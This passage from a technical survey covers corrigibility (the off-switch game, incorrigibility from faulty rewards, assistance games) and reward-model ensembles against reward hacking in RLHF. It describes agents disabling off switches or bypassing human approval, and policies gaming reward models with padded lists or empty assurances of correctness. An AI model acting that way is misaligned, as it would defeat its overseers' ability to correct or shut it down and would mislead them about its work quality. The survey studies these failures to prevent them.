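where σⱼ² is the variance of weight j and φⱼ is the output's value for feature j, measured from the training average. Outputs far from that average therefore tend to have high variance whether or not their reward is wrong. An output that resembles the training data has low variance, even if the inferred reward badly misjudges it.

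## Why an agent unsure of its reward may accept correction

An agent may infer the wrong reward even when it is careful, so people need to be able to switch it off. An ordinary reward maximiser has a reason to prevent this, because it gets no more reward once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the reward could remove that reason without a separate rule requiring obedience.

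### The off-switch game

The game has a robot, a human and one proposed action. The robot moves first. It can take the action immediately, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. If taken, the action is worth U to the human whether or not the robot waited.

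The case for waiting has several premises. The robot's only goal is to maximise the human's utility, so the two share a payoff. The robot doesn't know the value of U but has a probability distribution over it. The human knows whether U is positive and chooses accordingly. Consulting her doesn't lower the payoff, and the robot has no other way to learn about U.

Given these premises, the human allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that doesn't wait must choose before it learns anything about U, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative.

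Suppose that the action's utility, U, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the action in the bad case. The robot gains 4 points by leaving its off switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

The human's choice depends on U, so this robot can't simply plan with the average, E[U], as it could if it had nothing more to learn about its reward. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], and the robot could always do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off. The robot must therefore treat the switch as a source of evidence about U rather than as a random hazard.

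### How reliable the human has to be

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p.

The expected value of waiting falls to 2 at p = 0.4, and above that error rate the robot does better by acting without consulting her. More generally, if the stakes are the same and the robot assigns a probability q of at least one half to the action being good, waiting is worth 10(1 − q − p) more than acting. Waiting is therefore better only when the human's error rate, p, is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong, 1 − q. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes the game in similar terms, with one probability that the human acts rationally and another that the action is better than shutting down.

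People usually make more mistakes when less is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human permits the action with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human is noticeably more likely to permit better actions. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. When Δ is negative, the robot has a reason to avoid her judgement. Avoiding it is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

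*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these assumptions about the shape of the robot's beliefs and the human's errors, and proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. A designer still has to know how often and when the human errs.

### When the agent becomes confident

The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot learns. With a perfectly rational human and μ = 2, the formula gives a gain of 3.07 when σ is 10 but less than 0.01 when σ is 1, so small that even a slight drawback to asking would outweigh it. A robot that is certain of U will wait only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human first communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate her utilities. If her rationality is limited, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain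 about them.

An agent with good grounds for confidence in its reward needs less correction, but may still need some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows exactly what the human wants may still lack some fact about the world that the human knows. Unjustified confidence doesn't reduce the need for correction, and a reward posterior can become very narrow even when every hypothesis in it is wrong.

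Designers can make a robot too unsure of its reward. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot received a noisy signal of a customer's preferences, and the designer could make it treat the signal as noisier than it was. This strengthened the robot's incentive to wait for human approval but lowered the value of its choices, which was highest when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that doesn't know which action to propose gains little from a human who can only approve or reject its proposal.

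A better agent would be confident in familiar situations and become unsure again in new ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) analyses an agent that asks a mentor for help when its state is far from anything it has experienced. Under standard assumptions from online learning, the agent does nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The guarantee depends on a measure of distance that indicates when old experience still applies. Such a measure may be easy to define for a robot crossing a grid, but it is much harder to define for a language model.

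### When the agent is uncertain about the wrong thing

An agent can be properly uncertain about one part of its reward and completely wrong about another. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where a single programming error removes the incentive to accept correction. A number θ, known only to the human, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 when θ is 0 and −50 when θ is 1. The human recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

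In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That value is either 2 or 54, and both are higher than the value of the safe action. The faulty robot is still unsure about θ, but no evidence about θ could change its choice, so it ignores both the human's recommendation and an instruction to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 points to the expected reward. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no strategy available to the human gives a positive expected reward.

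The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes a correct posterior. Carey thinks this assumption is least appropriate when a shutdown button matters most, since the button is there in case everything else has failed. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives her an expected reward of 0.9.

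Hard-coding also fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the states where the button works. A large reward for shutting down removes the motive for this detour, but it makes a correctly programmed robot shut down too. The designers could instead set the shutdown reward equal to the reward the robot would have expected from carrying on. The robot then accepts shutdown if the detour would slightly reduce its expected reward, but takes the detour if it would slightly increase it. Carey leaves this problem open and argues for designs whose safety depends on one small, verified component instead of an entire prior and reward function.

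*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also relies less on uncertainty. An agent is corrigible if it allows people to correct it or shut it down. The paper makes this part of the agent's goals through a small set of utilities, including a penalty related to whether the off switch works. It proves that these utilities are sufficient for corrigibility in an adapted off-switch game. Developers still have to implement the utilities correctly, but they don't need a correct account of everything people value.

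### What obedience costs

A robot that always obeys is easy to stop, but it can't do better than the person giving the orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at each step, uses the orders as evidence about the human's reward, and then chooses an action. They measure the probability that the robot follows an order, which they call its obedience, and how much more reward it earns than it would by always obeying.

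If the robot's model is correct, acting on its posterior never does worse on average than blind obedience, and does strictly better when the human sometimes gives bad orders. As the robot learns, it ends up following only optimal orders, so its obedience falls to the rate at which the human is right. A less rational human leaves the robot more room to improve on her orders, but those orders are also noisier evidence, so the robot takes longer to benefit.

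These results reverse when the robot's model lacks a feature the human cares about. In simulations with ten actions, a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the right model and still outperformed blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

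They also propose a test for missing features, designed for a robot that picks the reward under which the human's orders are most likely. After a single order, such a robot should nearly always choose the action the human ordered, because it can adjust the reward until that action is optimal. It chooses differently only if no reward it can represent would justify the order. The robot therefore obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often a reward fitted to each order alone reproduces that order. If the rate is well below one, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

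The test can work as an alarm in practice because it uses only the human's orders, not the true reward. But it can easily fail to detect that a feature the human cares about is missing, because with enough other features, some combination will justify almost any single order. Carey argues more broadly that a system that guards against only some kinds of wrong model will remain incorrigible when its model is wrong in other ways.

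### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Her assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

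| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person decides using only what she knows. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she blocks it, and +2 on version 2.0, so she allows it. The expected payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately, which is worth +1 on average, and waits only when the code is modern, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore does better by sometimes bypassing the person, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her interests.

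If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she would run only compatible code, the payoff would rise to 2, and waiting would be optimal again. Garber and colleagues prove in general that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision. When neither side does, the assistant can defer less often if the human is given more information, the assistant is given less, or the two are given a limited channel of communication. Their model still assumes that human feedback is free. Freedman and Gleave had earlier found that the original result depends on this assumption.

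This may be the most serious objection for oversight, because it applies even when nobody makes a mistake. An agent that reads far more than its overseer can will often have private information, and if it is trained purely for the best shared outcome, it may learn to act on that information without asking.

### From one decision to a whole task

The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and parameters θ that only the human observes. The robot has to help while it is still learning θ from the human's behaviour.

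A human's behaviour can be ambiguous even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose her action is the only best one under her true goal but one of three equally good ones under another goal. A robot that starts with even odds on the two goals can raise the probability of the true goal only to 75% after seeing that action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that such a ceiling exists and studies a solution in which the human chooses actions partly to teach and the robot takes this into account when interpreting them.

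Finding good strategies for both players is also computationally hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. Over many rounds, the algorithms guarantee the pair about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward the best joint strategy would have earned. The paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

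### AssistanceZero

Most early experiments with assistance games used small grids and at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the game *Minecraft*, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the human does. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

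The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With a simulated human, the PPO assistant built essentially none of the house. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to do nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, along with some other changes, raised its share to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward is no longer that of an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more by preventing the human from acting.

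AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts from the game's history which block belongs in each location and what the human will do next. A tree search then simulates possible sequences of actions and scores them with these predictions, averaging the reward over the predicted goals. This lets the assistant start on parts that most houses share, such as digging out the foundation, and leave details until it has more evidence. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

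The quality of the assistant also depended on how the human was simulated in training. Human models that chose near-optimal actions predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from training with a human model that combined planning with imitation of five real players, recorded over 18 sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues used this human model to compare AssistanceZero with an assistant that predicts human actions, similar to code autocompletion, and with a version of that assistant fine-tuned to imitate an expert human assistant. They then had 16 people build a house alone and with three of the assistants.

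| Assistant | Simulated human's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Participants' helpfulness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Action prediction | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by its response to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced blocks too. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, which follows from treating a correction as evidence about the goal.

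The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF but has no full RLHF baseline, because people would struggle to judge single actions such as a step to the left. The experiment also has no off switch, so it supports the claim that an uncertain agent learns from correction, but not the claim that such an agent would allow shutdown. Training also used the true reward for each house, so the assistant had to find out which house the person wanted but never had to deal with a faulty definition of success.

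### Learning when to ask

A well-timed question can prevent a mistake that would otherwise need correcting. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that language models can recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity but rarely ask for clarification on their own. The paper attributes this to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful and gives no credit for admitting that the request is unclear.

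Developers can reward asking directly, but they then have to decide how much a question is worth. *PACT* (2026), which covers robots that help a person over many days, gives 1 point for correctly going ahead without asking, 1 − c for a necessary question, −c for an unnecessary one and −1 for failing to ask when it was needed. If a question is needed with probability q, asking is worth q − c and going ahead is worth 1 − 2q, so the robot should ask when q is above (1 + c)/3. Even with no penalty for asking (c = 0), it should ask only when q is above 1/3. In the off-switch game, by contrast, consulting a reliable human without penalty is never a mistake, because the incentive to ask comes from the value of the human's information rather than from points the designer chose.

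*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines two measures in one score: the share of an agent's questions that were necessary, and the share of necessary questions that it asked. An agent therefore can't do well by asking about everything. Training on a step-by-step version of this score improved both measures on new database-query and software-engineering tasks, and agents also completed more tasks. Training in one domain also improved results in the other. The paper takes this as evidence of a general skill, although agents in both domains asked for help through the same tool.

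*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with a reward for informative questions and a bonus that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. Models trained with only the reward for informative questions asked useful questions too rarely, while those trained with only the bonus asked more often but less productively. The method requires requests labeled as ambiguous or not, and a simulated user who answers accurately. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) stays closer to the original theory by treating a conversation as an assistance game and choosing questions by their expected value. Its assistant has an imperfect model of the user, which makes the test more realistic, but the user is still simulated.

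Real people may not know what a robot's question is meant to find out. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot focus its questions on the reward features it was least sure of and tell the person which features to consider when answering. In simulation, the targeted questions beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with human users, targeting and explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward, and each made the other more effective. In the off-switch game, such an explanation would lower p, the chance that the human makes the wrong choice, giving the robot more reason to wait for her.

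## Ensembles of reward models in language-model training

In the simplest form of RLHF, people give all their feedback before the policy starts training, so nobody can rate the unusual responses it produces later. Developers can still get some warning of these responses by training several reward models on the same feedback. The models mostly agree on ordinary responses, because they all learned from similar examples, but their scores may diverge on unusual ones, where the data constrain them less. An ensemble is a group of such models and a rule for combining their scores into a single reward.

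### Three ways to combine scores

Coste and colleagues compare three rules. If R₁, …, R_k are the scores that k reward models give to the same response, the rules are

- mean: μ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- minimum: min Rᵢ
- variance penalty: μ − λσ², where σ² = (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − μ)² and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The mean offers little protection, because a single model with a large enough error can raise it. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. The variance penalty, a form of pessimism, lowers a response's reward in proportion to how much the models disagree about it.

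Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same question. A hacked answer, which exploits a flaw in most of the models, gets 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. An honest answer gets 1.5 from every model.

| Rule | Honest answer | Hacked answer | Hacked answer if the fifth model also gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | **2.0** | **3** |
| Minimum | **1.5** | −2 | **3** |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | **1.5** | 0 | **3** |

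The mean picks the hacked answer, while the other two rules pick the honest one. The hacked answer's scores have a variance of 4, so any λ above 0.125 is enough for the variance penalty to change the choice. But if the fifth model also gives the hacked answer a 3, the variance is zero, the minimum is 3, and all three rules pick the hacked answer. The rules differ only in how they handle disagreement, so none can correct a common-mode error, one that all the models make on the same output.

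The variance penalty can also make a response's reward lower than the score any of the models gave it. Scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so with λ = 0.5 the response receives a reward of 0. The rule penalises one unusually high score just as much as one unusually low score.

A more serious problem is that Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, which can differ between models and between prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes it meaningless to take the minimum across models. If the fifth model in the example adds 5 to both its scores, it still ranks the honest answer higher. But the hacked answer now gets 3 from every model, while the honest one gets 1.5 from four models and 6.5 from the fifth, so both cautious rules now rank the hacked answer higher. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues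 add a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each preference pair, which pulls every model towards the same zero point.

### One formula for all three rules

Researchers first proposed these rules as heuristics. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three follow from a single formula, as limits or as an approximation.

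They start with a distribution p over the possible rewards for a response. For an ensemble, p can simply give each model's score equal probability. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay for the change in proportion to the KL divergence between them. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }.

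To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero, with a multiplier ν to keep the probabilities summing to one:

r + β(log Q(r) + 1) − β log p(r) − ν = 0.

Solving for Q gives

Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / C, with C = E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The adversary therefore shifts probability towards low rewards. Since log(Q*/p) = −r/β − log C, the KL term is β KL(Q* ‖ p) = −E_Q*[r] − β log C. Adding E_Q*[r] cancels the first part, which leaves

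r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, any change to p is too expensive, so Q stays at p and r̃ is the mean. For very small β, it helps to take the lowest score, R_min, out of the logarithm:

r̃ = R_min − β log[(1/k) Σ exp(−(Rᵢ − R_min)/β)].

As β approaches zero, every term in the sum vanishes except those from the models that gave the lowest score. The logarithm then approaches a constant, so its product with β approaches zero and r̃ approaches the lowest score.

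The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the scores have a long tail on the low side. If p is a normal distribution, κ₃ and all the later terms are zero, and the formula is exactly a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions the penalty is an approximation, and a poor one when β is small. For the hacked answer with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, the formula and the variance penalty compare as follows.

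| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18 |

The honest answer scores 1.5 at every β, so the exact formula ranks it higher once β is below about 4.8. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives the other response a value close to its minimum score of −2, while the approximation gives a value far below any score in the ensemble. The exact formula also treats unusually high scores more sensibly. At β = 1, it gives 1.22 to the response with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, whereas the variance penalty gave 0.

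Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the later terms. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. They calculate the variance by dividing by k − 1 instead of k, which would raise the variance of the hacked answer's scores from 4 to 5.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the strength of the KL penalty, so that developers no longer need to choose λ separately. But the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the base policy, while β limits how far the adversary can distort the reward. Hahami and colleagues equate the two for simplicity and acknowledge that they could differ. The choice matters a great deal in practice. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in many of their runs, which would imply λ = 50, a hundred times the value of 0.5 that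 worked best in their best-of-n experiments.

The paper reports no experiments, so its recommended λ is untested. The mathematics does not by itself favour caution either, since a Bayesian derivation in the same paper leads to β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which rewards uncertainty. At β = 1, this version gives the hacked answer a score of 2.78, well above its mean. Hahami and colleagues choose the cautious version to prevent reward hacking. The formula does make clear what each rule assumes. The mean ignores uncertainty, the minimum assumes that the reward may be arbitrarily wrong within the range of the ensemble's scores, and the variance penalty assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

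### An experiment with simulated labels

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with the gold-model method. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The labels covered responses to 46,000 prompts. They ran the experiments once with clean labels and once with a quarter of the labels flipped.

Each ensemble had five members, all built from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which determined the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training data.

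In these experiments, choosing the most accurate of the five models would not have worked as a substitute for an ensemble. The model with the highest loss on held-out data was not overoptimised, while others with lower losses were.

For best-of-n, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt (a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats). With the 44-million-parameter models, all three rules ended with a higher gold score than the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never fell with the minimum rule or the variance penalty, but it eventually fell with the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

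The 75% figure suggests a larger improvement than a user would notice, because a percentage change in a score depends on where the scale has its zero. Coste and colleagues compared final responses directly, with noisy labels and the same models, and the gold model scored each rule's response above a single model's about 58% of the time. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

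Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance, even when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, twenty times as strong, and the policy then performed significantly worse.

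Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the scores during PPO. With noisy labels, it rose to about 2.5 times its initial value when they trained on the mean, but to only about 1.2 times with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. One would expect this if training on the mean leads the policy to responses that some models overrate.

Developers can measure this variance without knowing the true reward, so they could use it as a warning sign while training on the mean. It is less useful once it is part of the reward, because the policy can then increase its reward by keeping the variance low, either by giving better responses or by finding errors that all the models share.

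Ensembles of four reward models performed about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Most reasonable values of λ worked.

### An experiment with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and varied the ensembles more. They covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the source. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences between responses, and those for the third learned from examples labelled by whether one text follows from another.

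The researchers pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a pretrain ensemble come from five separate pretraining runs. The members of a fine-tune ensemble share one pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

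The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out preference data. For Reddit summaries, the 25 largest had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often chose different responses under best-of-n. Given 16 candidate summaries, two of these models picked the same one 57% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 40% of the time if they did not.

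Whether reward models share a pretraining run affects how much hacking an ensemble can reveal. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from other pretraining runs gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement was specific to the model that chose them. Models that shared its pretraining gave them 2.63, which revealed less than half of the overestimate that the separately pretrained models did.

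Eisenstein and colleagues trained an even larger T5 model on the same preference data to measure quality. The table covers reward models with 3 billion parameters and the mean rule. It shows the percentage of prompts on which the larger model scored the best-of-n response above a response from the base policy.

| Task | Pretrain ensemble | Fine-tune ensemble | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 90.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
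| Helpful assistant, best of 32 | 81.6% | 80.5% | 77.9% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model, and separate pretraining helped more than separate fine-tuning. How the models' scores were combined mattered less. On Reddit summaries, the pretrain ensemble had a win rate of 90% using the mean, 89.5% using the mean minus the standard deviation, and 88.3% using the minimum. Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the minimum, which are more cautious, slightly beat the mean on this task only when the reward models were smaller.

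Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the base policy and exposed more reward hacking. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, reducing the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger evaluator's average score from −0.46 to −1.78 when training used a single model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 when it used the mean of a pretrain ensemble. With larger reward models, pretrain ensembles avoided such a drop.

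The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared responses using PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on these data. Its comparisons also favoured the ensembles, but showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning than the T5 evaluator's did.

The researchers then looked at what the trained policies were writing. They found five changes that occurred both with the individual reward models and with the pretrain ensemble:

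- The helpful assistant gave many more answers in the form of a list. In the preference data about 8% of responses had this form, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the proportion was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the ones they preferred were much shorter than those the policy learned to write.
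- Reddit summaries also copied more from the post. The longest stretch of text shared with the original doubled.
- News summaries became shorter. A short summary makes fewer claims that could contradict the source.
- News summaries also became vaguer, with fewer numbers.

Averaging reward models can't remove errors that all of them share. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it for responses very unlike the human-judged ones in the training data, because the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

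### Why the conclusions differ

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and, with a small KL penalty, in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In both sets of experiments, though, ensembles usually beat single models and worked better alongside a KL penalty. The two groups disagree mostly about the errors that remain.

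In the first experiment, the gold model both produced the labels and scored the results. If it overrated long answers, a reward model that learned to overrate them would be correct by definition. The errors that the experiment could detect came from the small size of the reward models, the flipped labels and chance in fine-tuning. All five ensemble members had the same size and the same flipped labels, so only the errors due to chance could differ between them. The large benefit from the ensembles suggests that these errors caused much of the harm, since they are the ones an ensemble is best at reducing.

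Human labels introduce errors that don't depend on randomness in training. If people slightly prefer longer summaries, perhaps because longer ones tend to contain more information, every reward model can learn to reward length itself. Training a language model on that reward then makes its summaries far longer than people wanted. Reward models with different fine-tuning seeds, or even separate pretraining runs, can still share this error because they learn from the same labels.

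The measurements also differed. Gold scores can't show a fault that the gold model doesn't detect. Coste and colleagues include a few sample responses, including one from the policy trained with PPO and the variance penalty, which they regard as a strong result. Asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the policy names the right airport but places it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. A policy of this size may not have learned the distance, so the mistake is not necessarily reward hacking. But if such errors remain as the score rises, the higher score is weak evidence that people would be satisfied. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and the padded summaries because they looked for particular changes in the text.

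Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence at several strengths of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked scores during a run. Partway through a run, a policy may not yet exploit the reward model as fully as it could at that distance from the base policy.

Label noise may explain why the two experiments disagree about the mean. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the mean failed only when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Hahami and colleagues add that taking the minimum wastes information when an ensemble is small or its members are highly correlated, because it discards every score except the lowest.

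*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain why ensembles work. It proves that if a proxy reward is close to the true reward on the base policy's responses, a policy trained on the proxy will do nearly as well on the true reward. The paper applies this bound to the average of several reward models drawn from a distribution, such as separate training runs, and derives how quickly the average converges as the ensemble grows. More runs bring the average closer to what a typical run would learn, so they don't correct an error that every run shares, such as overrating lists.

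For developers who train on human judgements, Eisenstein and colleagues' result is the better guide, because their reward models could inherit the same kinds of bias from the data. But both experiments used policies and reward models tiny by current standards, so the exact gains may not carry over to larger models.

### Four evaluators on a mathematics benchmark

A more recent test used an ensemble of different language models. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy to solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, without using the correct answers. They gave each of the policy's solutions to an evaluator with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigned to "Yes".

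The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about 4 billion parameters. In the first experiment it served as its own evaluator, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with a reward based on the correct answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, and they repeated the final answer or included empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

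Rentschler and Roberts then added three evaluators from other developers, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo-Base, all kept frozen during training. The new reward was the average of the four logarithms. It was smoother than the earlier reward, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy learned to produce the same kind of empty reasoning, and most of the evaluators rewarded it.

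These evaluators differed from one another much more than Coste and colleagues' five copies of one model did. They were pretrained separately and varied in size, yet the same persuasive phrases worked on most of them. One plausible reason is that language models in general tend to agree with confident statements, a tendency Rentschler and Roberts compare to acquiescence bias in survey respondents.

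The researchers tried only averaging the evaluators' log probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more cautious rule would have helped. Averaging logarithms is already somewhat cautious. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns 1%, the response gets a lower reward than one rated 50% by all four, even though its average probability is about 75%. But not all of the evaluators endorsed the bad solutions, though most did, so using the lowest score might have delayed or prevented the collapse. The ensemble also had two weak members. One was the policy itself, and in an earlier experiment with SmolLM3 as the only evaluator, accuracy had also peaked and then declined.

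The researchers got better results when they returned to a single evaluator and gave it the correct answers to a small fraction of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator had answers for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when it had answers for 1%. The policy's prompt was the same whether or not the evaluator had the answer, so the policy had no obvious way to distinguish the solutions that could be checked, and a habit of writing persuasive nonsense would sometimes be penalized.

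Here, a few known answers helped more than three additional models. The paper used only one benchmark, whose answers are easy to check, and didn't try combining known answers with an ensemble. For tasks with no answer key, people would have to supply the reliable judgements, but the experiment suggests they might not need to supply many.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one, and pretraining each separately repeats the step that takes the most computation. Researchers have therefore tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from something closer to a single model.

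The reward models in an ensemble can share most of their network. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a single backbone with three small output layers, or heads. The backbone turns text into a list of features, each head computes its own score from them, and the lowest of the three scores is the reward.

The choice of rule is important here. If head i has weights wᵢ and the features are f, the mean score is

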